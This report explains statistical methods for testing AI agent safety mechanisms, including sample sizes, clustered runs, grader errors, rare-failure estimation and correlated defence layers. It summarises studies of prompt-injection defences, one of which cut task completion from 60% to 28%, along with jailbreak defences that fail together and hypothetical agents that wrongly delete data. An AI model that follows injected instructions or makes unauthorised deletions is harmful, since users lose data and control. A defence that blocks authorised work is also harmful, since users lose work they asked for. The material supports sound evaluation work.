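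Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error in *Beyond Power Calculations*. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign, such as finding that a helpful mechanism does harm. In their example of a study with 6% power, described in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), a significant estimate is on average 9.7 times the true effect and has the wrong sign 24% of the time.

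Researchers who believe an exaggerated estimate may plan a follow-up study that is too small. If the team believes that its approval step prevents every deletion, it might plan only the 260 runs per arm needed to confirm that. If the step prevents only half of them, the follow-up will probably find no significant reduction, and the team may wrongly conclude that the step is useless. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating the likely exaggeration from a plausible effect size based on information from outside the study. A team may have little such information about a new safety mechanism, but it can still do the calculation for a mechanism that prevents half, or a quarter, of the failures.

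### Running the same tasks in both arms

If one arm happens to contain a larger share of dangerous tasks, it will tend to have more failures whether or not the mechanism works. Testers can avoid this by running the same tasks in both arms and comparing the results task by task.

When each result is either a failure or not, the usual way to compare the two arms is McNemar's test, which ignores tasks with the same result in both. Let *b* be the number of tasks where the agent failed only without the mechanism, and *c* the number where it failed only with the mechanism. If the mechanism did nothing, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. This approximation is unreliable for small counts, so the software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to an exact calculation when *b* +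 *c* is below 25.

Suppose an agent fails on 20 of 200 tasks without a mechanism and on 10 of the same 200 with it. Treating the arms as separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.09. If the 10 tasks that still fail were all among the original 20, then 10 tasks fail only without the mechanism (*b*), none fail only with it (*c*), and a paired test gives a p-value of 0.002. If none of the 10 were among the original 20, *b* is 20, *c* is 10 and the paired p-value is 0.10. Pairing helps only if the agent tends to fail on the same tasks in both arms.

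Pairing doesn't lower the p-value for the team with six deletions against none. With *b* at 6 and *c* at 0, McNemar's test gives 0.03, the same as Fisher's. Pairing would still protect the team from an unlucky division of tasks, but it can't make up for having seen only six failures.

The two counts are worth reporting in their own right, because *c* shows whether a change causes new failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used the test in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* to study whether clearer instructions help agents that operate a computer. They ran each task three times and counted it as reliably solved only if all three runs succeeded. With clearer instructions, GPT-5 gained 48 more reliably solved tasks than it lost. When they made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 20 more than it gained.

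For scores on a scale, the gain from pairing increases with the correlation between the scores in the two arms. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with a correlation of 0.5. Pairing there reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third, so a study needs a third fewer tasks for the same precision.

### Repeated and similar runs

The sample-size formula assumes independent runs. Runs in agent tests often aren't independent, because testers run each task several times or write many variants of one scenario, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always have the same result.

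If there are *m* runs of each task, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would give the same information. Suppose the team's 200 runs with the approval step consist of 20 runs of each of ten tasks. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the effective sample size is 69. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 19, and if ρ is 1, it is 10.

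Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formulas for rare failures, because the design effect describes only the variance. Clustering always makes a test with no failures more likely, sometimes much more likely. If 3% of tasks always lead to a wrongful deletion and the rest never do, ten randomly chosen tasks will include none of the dangerous ones 74% of the time. Running each task 20 or 2,000 times does not change that. With 200 different tasks, the chance of including no dangerous ones is 0.2%.

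Much current practice in AI evaluation goes back to Miller, an Anthropic researcher who brought together methods from the social sciences. Miller's main remedy for clustering is the clustered standard error. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, and the clustered version also accounts for how much the results within each group move together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one. The effective sample size falls with the square of that ratio, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

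*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that counting repeated runs as new tasks makes results look more precise than they are. The paper simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, giving every task its own probability of success. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025. Grouping the runs by task gave 0.073, about the same as running 46 tasks once each.

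With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average result has two parts:

variance = (variation between tasks)/*M* + (variation between runs of the same task)/(*M* × *N*)

Running the same tasks more times reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs of the same task. If the team cares only about these 20 tasks, it can ignore the variation between tasks, and enough repeated runs will make the estimate as precise as it likes. But a team testing a safety mechanism nearly always wants to know how the agent will do on other tasks of the same kind, and for that it needs more tasks.

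A reader can make these adjustments only if the report is clear about what it counts. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and reported that in four cases its response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640). This share arguably matters more than the share of prompts, because responses are what users receive.

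### Variation between identical runs

The same agent gives different results each time it runs the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and settings on the whole set ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who tests an agent once before a change and once after it could therefore see an improvement of several points even if the change did nothing.

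Runs still varied at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes the model always choose the most likely next word. Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change a word, and every later step builds on that word. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run went straight to one file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

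Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation they saw, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for variation between runs on the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a claim about software problems in general carries more uncertainty.

When failures are rare, the number of failures varies a lot from one set of runs to the next, relative to its average. An agent that fails in 1% of runs will fail five times on average in 500 independent runs. Two such sets of runs will differ by four or more failures about a quarter of the time, even if the agent has not changed. A change with no effect could therefore be followed by a drop from seven failures to three, which would look like a 57% reduction.

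### A guardrail tested on 14 tasks

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much these adjustments can matter. The study tested AttriGuard, a defence against prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in outside material that an agent reads. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still propose the same action if that material had less influence over it. Actions that pass this check go ahead, and the rest go to further review.

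An agent attempted 14 tasks, five times each with the AttriGuard defence and five times each without it. When outside material conflicted with the user's request, the agent took a specific unauthorised action in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard (24.3%) and in 2 of 70 with it (2.9%). The absolute reduction was 21.4 percentage points, and the relative reduction was 88%.

If all the runs were independent, the p-value would be below 0.001 and the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 11 to 32 points. But the runs covered only 14 different tasks, so Ahad and colleagues used a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. They recalculated the result thousands of times on random selections of the 14 tasks to see how much it varied. Their interval is 4.3 to 42.9 points, nearly twice as wide. The 70 runs per arm gave about as much precision as 22 independent runs would have.

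The interval still excludes zero, so the study is reasonable evidence that AttriGuard prevented this unauthorised action on tasks like these. It is weak evidence about the size of the reduction, since 4 points and 43 points would lead to very different decisions. The reduction was also not the study's main prediction. The researchers had expected the defence to interfere more with what the user wanted when the outside material conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but they found the opposite.

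Ahad and colleagues also counted how often the agent completed its ordinary task.

| Outside material | Tasks completed without AttriGuard | With AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 46 of 70 | 39 of 70 |
| Added text agreeing with the user | 60 of 70 | 50 of 70 |
| Added text conflicting with the user | 40 of 70 | 46 of 70 |

AttriGuard seems to have helped the agent complete tasks when it was under attack and hindered it otherwise. Taking the first and last rows at face value, the defence would increase the number of completed tasks only if more than half of all runs faced an attack. But these differences are too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. With 70 independent runs per arm and a success rate near 60%, the minimum detectable effect is about 23 percentage points, and a study that repeats 14 tasks may well be less sensitive.

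The agent's behaviour after a block helps explain how a defence can have both effects. In the runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked the unauthorised action 13 times, and in 12 of those cases the agent then did what the user wanted. AttriGuard also blocked nine actions that the user had authorised, and the agent recovered from none of those blocks.

### What a mechanism costs in useful work

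A mechanism can reduce failures simply by stopping the agent from working, so testers have to measure completed tasks as well as failures. Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that cancels actions it classifies as influenced by suspicious text. On 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, a better result than with the other defence, but it also reduced completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

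A mechanism can do just as much harm when its purpose is to help the agent succeed. Interrupting an agent that usually succeeds puts more successful runs at risk. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports tests of four versions of a system that steps in when it predicts that an agent is about to fail. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 46.7% of the time without interventions and 12% to 17% of the time with them. A much weaker agent, which succeeded on only 5.8% of tasks in a simulated household without interventions, did slightly better with them.

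Small studies often show that a safety mechanism helps without settling whether it reduces task performance. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of safety checks on upgrades to robot software, compared 15 pairs of simulations. The safety improvement had a p-value of 0.003, while the loss of task success had a p-value of 0.094. *Governed Capability Evolution* treats the second result as a sign of a real but modest loss and estimates that detecting a loss of that size with about 80% power would take 25 to 30 pairs. If it had reported only that the checks had no significant effect on task success, many readers would have concluded that there was no effect.

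To show that a mechanism reduces task completion only slightly, testers should choose the largest drop they would accept and check that the confidence interval excludes a larger one. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and the mechanism doesn't change that rate. Ruling out a drop of more than 5 percentage points, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, takes about 1,200 independent runs per arm. When failures are rare, a study large enough to detect a reduction in them will already have that many runs.

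### Errors by the grader

When there are thousands of runs, testers often use another language model, called a judge, to decide which ones count as failures. Judges make mistakes and are not always consistent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that judges based on Claude or Gemini typically change their verdicts 5% of the time when they grade the same item again.

How much the mistakes matter depends on the failure rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, met this problem at Pinterest, where they use a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. Let θ be the true rate, *r* the share of real violations that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

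*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of runs, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 harmless runs. The measured failure rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged runs are real failures. Dobi and colleagues point out that even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half the flags would be false.

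Even a large reduction in failures would barely change the number of these flags. If an approval step halved the true failure rate, flags in 100,000 runs would fall by only 4%, from 1,089 to about 1,044. Detecting a drop that small with 80% power takes about 840,000 runs per arm, compared with 47,000 with a perfect judge.

The simplest solution is for people to check every flagged run. In the example, they would read 1,089 runs instead of 100,000 and, if they made no mistakes, would confirm 90 failures. The measured rate would be 0.09%, a little below the true 0.1%, because the judge missed 10 failures. If a judge catches only half of all failures, the measured rate is half the true rate, so the upper bound from a test that finds no failures has to be doubled.

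Missed failures do not affect the relative reduction as long as the judge misses the same share in both arms. But a mechanism may change the kind of failure as well as the number. If an approval step stops obvious deletions and the agent makes less obvious ones instead, the judge might catch 90% of failures without the step and 45% with it. The measured failure rate would then halve even though the agent failed just as often. Checking the flagged runs would not reveal this, because the missed failures are among the runs the judge passed. Testers can check for this by planting known failures of both kinds and counting how many of each the judge catches.

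Another approach is to correct the measured rate with a formula. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening, solves the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for AI judges, with the error rates estimated from a sample that people have labelled. It works well for common failures. For rare ones, the testers need to know *f* very precisely. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless runs in the labelled sample, the 95% interval for *f* is about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a measured rate of 1.09%, the corrected failure rate could then be anything from below zero to about 0.7%, which is too wide a range to measure a rate of 0.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the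 judge is barely more likely to flag a failure than a harmless run.

No correction can help if the grading system never reports a failure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automatic check meant to catch faulty conversations. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model that graded them wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the developers had never connected its grades to the pass-or-fail check, which could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. The check could therefore report a failure rate of zero however many orders the agent got wrong.

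## Estimating very rare failures from fewer runs

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, more than most teams can carry out. Several methods estimate such low rates from a few hundred or a few thousand runs. Each relies on an assumption in place of most of the runs, and if the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be off by a factor of thousands.

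### Extrapolating from near misses

An agent that passes a test may have come close to failing, because language models choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk in use comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. But the highest probabilities often rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a team can measure the rise in a small test and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

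Testers start by drawing queries from the same source as real use and measuring the elicitation probability *p* of each one. They convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then take the ten highest scores and estimate *S* for each, which is the share of all queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, *S* is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Finally, they fit a straight line through the ten points:

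ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

To forecast the worst of *n* queries in deployment, Jones and colleagues set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for ψ. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest of many random values tends to follow one of three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose tail is a straight line on this scale.

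Suppose the fitted line puts the top 1 in 100 queries at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top 1 in 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with this tenfold increase in queries and, because the line is straight, halves again with each further one. The top 1 in 10,000 should then reach 10⁻², and the top 1 in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹. A team that ran 1,000 test queries once each would almost certainly see no failure, but 100,000 queries in deployment would typically include one that causes the failure about one time in ten.

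Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

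A forecast that is too low a third of the time can serve as a best guess but not as a 95% upper bound. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These misses are less alarming because most of the probabilities were tiny, but safety teams care about tiny probabilities.

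The reduction in runs also depends on being able to measure *p* with little computation. In most of these experiments, *p* was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model gives exactly. An agent can delete the wrong files in many ways, so a team would have to estimate *p* by running the agent many times on each task. Jones and colleagues did a smaller test of this kind, sampling at least 100 answers to each query, and the forecasts worked well.

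According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the method assumes that the tail stays straight out to the scale of deployment and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred such prompts. A test of a million prompts will probably include none, so a line fitted to its results will not account for these failures.

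They tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. To fix this, they train the model until its worst scores follow the line. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But the training needs a large set of scored prompts that includes the dangerous kinds. Jones and colleagues also leave out attackers who adapt their queries to the model's replies.

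### Testing the dangerous cases more often

A team can also do more of its runs on the kinds of tasks where it expects failures. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 involves cleaning up a folder that several people share, and the agent wrongly deletes data in 2% of those tasks and never in any others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000, so 2,000 runs on the usual mix of tasks would produce 0.04 failures on average. If the team instead uses shared-folder tasks for half of its 2,000 runs, it can expect about 20 failures.

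Twenty failures in 2,000 runs is a rate of 1%, which overestimates the failure rate in real use because shared-folder tasks make up half of the test but only 0.1% of real use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result by the probability of that kind of task in real use divided by its probability in the test. For shared-folder tasks, the weight is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The 20 failures therefore count as 0.04 failures, and the estimated failure rate is 0.04/2,000, or 1 in 50,000.

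Suppose the agent has another weakness the team doesn't know about. In 1 task in 10,000, a folder contains a link to files stored elsewhere, and half the time the agent follows the link and deletes them. This raises the true failure rate to 7 in 100,000. About 95% of the time, the team's 1,000 runs on other tasks will include no such failure, and the team will still report about 1 in 50,000. The rest of the time, the runs will usually include one such failure with a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, nearly 15 times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but almost no single test produces one close to the true rate.

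The team saw no failures in 1,000 runs on the other tasks, which make up 99.9% of real use. This only rules out failure rates above 0.3% on those tasks, so the upper bound on the overall rate is also about 0.3%, or 150 times the estimate of 1 in 50,000. The team can claim a much lower rate only if it assumes that it knows which tasks the failures occur on.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, which certifies ships and industrial systems, gives the example of a car following another car. A statistical model learns from each simulated run where the boundary between safe braking and a collision seems to lie, and picks the next runs near it. The article recommends also drawing part of every test from normal conditions, in case the search for dangerous ones has missed some. Searching near the boundary suits cars because speed and distance vary smoothly,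 so the conditions for a near miss are close to those for a crash. It's much less clear which runs of an AI agent are close to one where it wrongly deletes something.

To estimate rare failures in language models, researchers change the model so that it fails more often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that testing one answer per request understates how many requests can produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but the model answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. They then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.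 This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can, since otherwise some failures can never appear in the test. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in the original model's choices. Even so, the altered model may make some kinds of failure common and leave others almost as rare as before. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. When one of these still-rare failures does appear, its weight in the estimate can be enormous. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes an extreme version of the problem in methods that search for dangerous inputs. For the rarest events, the search often finds no such inputs, and the method then estimates zero.

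Weights are harder to control in long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% less likely than the original does, the run's weight is about 23,000. Yang and colleagues train the altered model to produce the event more often while keeping the weights stable. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The events were artificial ones with known probabilities, such as the appearance of certain words, and the models were far smaller than those behind current agents.

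Both methods estimate the chance of failure for one fixed input, and the chance for another input can be very different. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. One rewording raised the model Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A team that wants a failure rate for real use still has to sample the inputs that users send. It also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs no such access and searches for the prompts that produce severe behaviour.

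### Splitting a long task into stages

Some failures happen only after several unlikely steps. Suppose an agent destroys a backup only if it opens the backup folder (1 run in 100), then mistakes the backup for a temporary copy (1 in 100 of those runs), then deletes it without checking (1 in 100 of those). The failure rate is 1 in a million. A team can save the agent's state whenever it reaches a new stage and start many new runs from the saved states. The team can then estimate each of the three rates from about a thousand runs and multiply them to get the overall failure rate.

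This technique, called multilevel splitting, works well if nearly all failures pass through the chosen stages and the team has enough different saved states. A thousand runs from ten saved states may provide little more information than ten independent runs. Testers also need to measure progress towards the failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity to judge which partly written answers are likely to end in failure, and gives those more of the remaining samples. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no natural way to score how close a safe run came to an event such as an agent deleting important data, and that learning a score requires examples of failures that are too rare to observe.

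In the certificates of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, by contrast, testers prepare the starting state for each stage themselves. Their example, which uses data from a published evaluation of two Gemini models, is a dangerous task with four stages. The agent fails all ten tests at each stage. If its chance of passing is *p* at every stage, the 97.5% upper bound on *p* after these forty failures is 8.8%. The chance of passing all four stages in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. This limit is no higher if the chance of passing differs between stages.

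Forty runs of the whole task without a success would rule out only a success rate above 1 in 11. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 16,600 would take about 61,000 such runs. Splitting the task into stages therefore greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but how far the result can be trusted depends on what happens after an attempt (one try at one stage) fails.

- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In *B* attempts, such a streak can begin at *B* − 3 points, so the chance of finishing is at most (*B* − 3)/16,600. This stays within 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185.
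- If the agent keeps the stages it has completed, it needs only four successes in total. With *p* at 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the 1% limit allows only 10.

Many real agents are closer to the second case, because they save files and notes as they work.

Both results rest on the untested transport assumption that the agent's chance of passing a stage is never higher in real use than from the prepared state, whatever has happened so far. Suppose that in 5% of real campaigns, a user supplies a hint that lets the agent pass every stage. If the tests included such hints equally often, the agent would pass each stage in 5% of tests, and there would be a 13% chance that it failed all forty. Multiplying the four stages' pass rates would give an estimate of 1 in 160,000 for finishing the task, but the agent would actually finish it in 5%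 of campaigns.

An average success rate for each stage is therefore not enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a similar result by Bishop and Povyakalo for systems that fail only when every component fails. If the failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately gives no better bound than testing the whole system. They also cite earlier work in which estimates from separate stages were lower than the agent's actual success rate on the whole task.

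### Proving the parts that are ordinary code

Nobody can check a language model on every possible input, but some of the software around it is simple enough to analyse completely. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines this kind of analysis with sampling. The paper's tool divides the possible inputs into regions according to the branches in the program. It then uses a solver (a program that decides logical and arithmetical questions) to check whether every input in a region leads to the same result. The tool samples only from the regions the solver can't settle.

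One of their examples is a small safety monitor that returns "SAFE" for any input below 50 and does a more complicated calculation for the rest. In this example, 99.43% of inputs are below 50, and one call to the solver proves that they all get the same result. The solver may fail on the other 0.57%. Sampling only from those is about 176 times as informative per run as sampling from all inputs.

If a proof covers everything except a share *w* of real inputs, the overall failure rate is *w* times the failure rate in the remainder. Ruling out an overall rate of τ then takes about

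3*w*/τ

clean runs, all drawn from the remainder. For a failure rate of 1 in a billion, sampling alone takes three billion runs. If the proof covers all but 1 in 1,000 inputs, three million are enough, and if it covers all but 1 in a million, 3,000 are enough. If the remainder is no larger than τ, no runs are needed. Ray and Thakkar calculated these figures and did not run a test of that size. In their experiments on 126 small programs, the tool obtained an exact failure rate for 59.

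The calculation assumes that the code always gives the same output for the same input, that the testers know how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and that they can sample from the unproved region. The second assumption is the hardest to meet for an agent, because its model produces the inputs to the safety mechanism, and a model update or an attack can suddenly change them. A proof that covers all inputs avoids this problem because it holds however the agent behaves.

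A spending limit suits this method very well. The code adds a proposed payment to the total so far and refuses it if the sum exceeds the limit, and a solver can check that arithmetic for every possible amount. A permission check that allows only certain tools or accounts suits it nearly as well. A permission check that reads file paths is harder to verify, because paths are text and may contain links to other locations. Ray and Thakkar's tool handles only integer arithmetic, and 158 of the 601 programs they first considered used features it does not support.

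Even a complete proof covers only the analysed code, so testing has to cover the failures that the proof leaves out. An agent could still overspend if it found a way to pay without going through the check, and a $500 limit doesn't stop a foolish purchase for $499.

This method does not suit a model-based monitor, such as the classifier in Claude Code. The monitor is a large neural network that takes text as input, so it has no small set of branches for a solver to work through. There is also no formal definition of what the monitor should catch, because whether a deletion is wrong depends on what the user wanted.

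The two kinds of mechanism can work together, though. Suppose a permission check gives an agent read-only access in 99.9% of runs, and someone has proved that it can't delete anything in those runs. Ruling out an overall rate of 1 wrongful deletion in a million runs then takes about 3,000 clean runs with write access, instead of three million ordinary runs. Those 3,000 runs have to resemble the real runs in which the agent gets write access, and those real runs are probably the hardest to simulate.

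### Starting from earlier evidence

A team often has some reason to trust an agent before the test begins, such as the record of an earlier version. Bayesian inference can use that evidence, but the result depends heavily on the prior distribution, and nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and other software reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system after the test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes this worst-case prior as the most conservative set of beliefs consistent with what the assessor knows.

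Suppose the team is 90% sure that its agent fails at most once in 100,000 runs and has no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. It wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because an agent that barely misses the limit is the unacceptable agent most likely to pass the test. If θ is the initial confidence, ε the low failure rate and *b* the limit, the confidence after *n* clean runs is at least

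θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

| Initial confidence that the agent fails at most once in 100,000 runs | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 755 |

With 90% initial confidence, the team needs 755 runs, about a quarter of the 2,995 that the ordinary bound requires, but with 10% it needs many more. The comparison is loose because a Bayesian probability and a confidence level mean different things. The method is conservative only about what the assessor didn't specify. If the 90% is too optimistic, 755 runs are too few, and the team can't detect this from the calculation.

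*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent, and reviews work on how to argue that a new version of a system is better than an old one. That argument is easier to make for a nuclear plant's shutdown software, where engineers can list every change, than for an agent whose model has been retrained.

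### Multiplying the failure rates of several layers

Developers rarely rely on one safety mechanism. Multiplying the mechanisms' failure rates gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. In that case, if a monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 100 and an approval step also misses 1 in 100, the two together would miss 1 in 10,000. A third such layer would bring that down to 1 in a million, and testers could confirm each layer's rate with a few hundred trials. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which combining several techniques this way reduces the chance of a safety failure to 1 in 10 billion.

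The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that 1 dangerous action in 1,000 has a feature that defeats every layer, such as a customer database in a folder called "temp". The monitor sees a harmless name, and so does the person who approves the action. Each layer still misses 1 action in 100 overall, so only a tenth of its misses have this shared cause. With *q*₀ as the chance that the shared cause is present, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ as the chances that each layer fails without it, the chance that both fail is

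*q*₀ + (1 − *q*₀) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

Here *q*₀ is 0.001, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are each about 0.009.

| Layers that each miss 1 action in 100 | All layers miss, if independent | All layers miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |

The third layer barely reduces the combined failure rate, and improving the first two would barely reduce it either, unless the improvement dealt with the misleading name. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, uses a similar formula to make the same point, that even a small shared cause can dominate the combined failure rate when the separate rates are low. In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the share of a layer's failures that come from common causes, which is 10% in this example.

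Testing the layers separately would never reveal the shared cause, because each layer's miss rate is the same with or without it. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions get past both layers, testers would have to try about 30,000 dangerous actions on the combined system and find that none gets through. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates seems to require fewer tests only because it assumes that the layers fail independently.

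Existing measurements give little support for assuming that defences fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of defences that the researchers could measure, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. If two layers each miss 1 action in 100, a correlation of 0.30 means that both miss the same action about 1 time in 330. Most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers grouped attacks by difficulty, which suggests that a hard attack tends to be hard for every defence to stop.

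Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with human approval shows the same tendency. The testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). Multiplying the two miss rates predicts that about 100 of the 1,053 commands would get past both, but 110 did. The gap is small only because the testers refused so few commands overall. They refused 14% of all the dangerous commands, so the 5% they caught among those the classifier allowed is a little over a third of what their overall rate suggests.

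Layers built on similar language models may share even more weaknesses. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write the same program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that researchers have since repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found many shared failures. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

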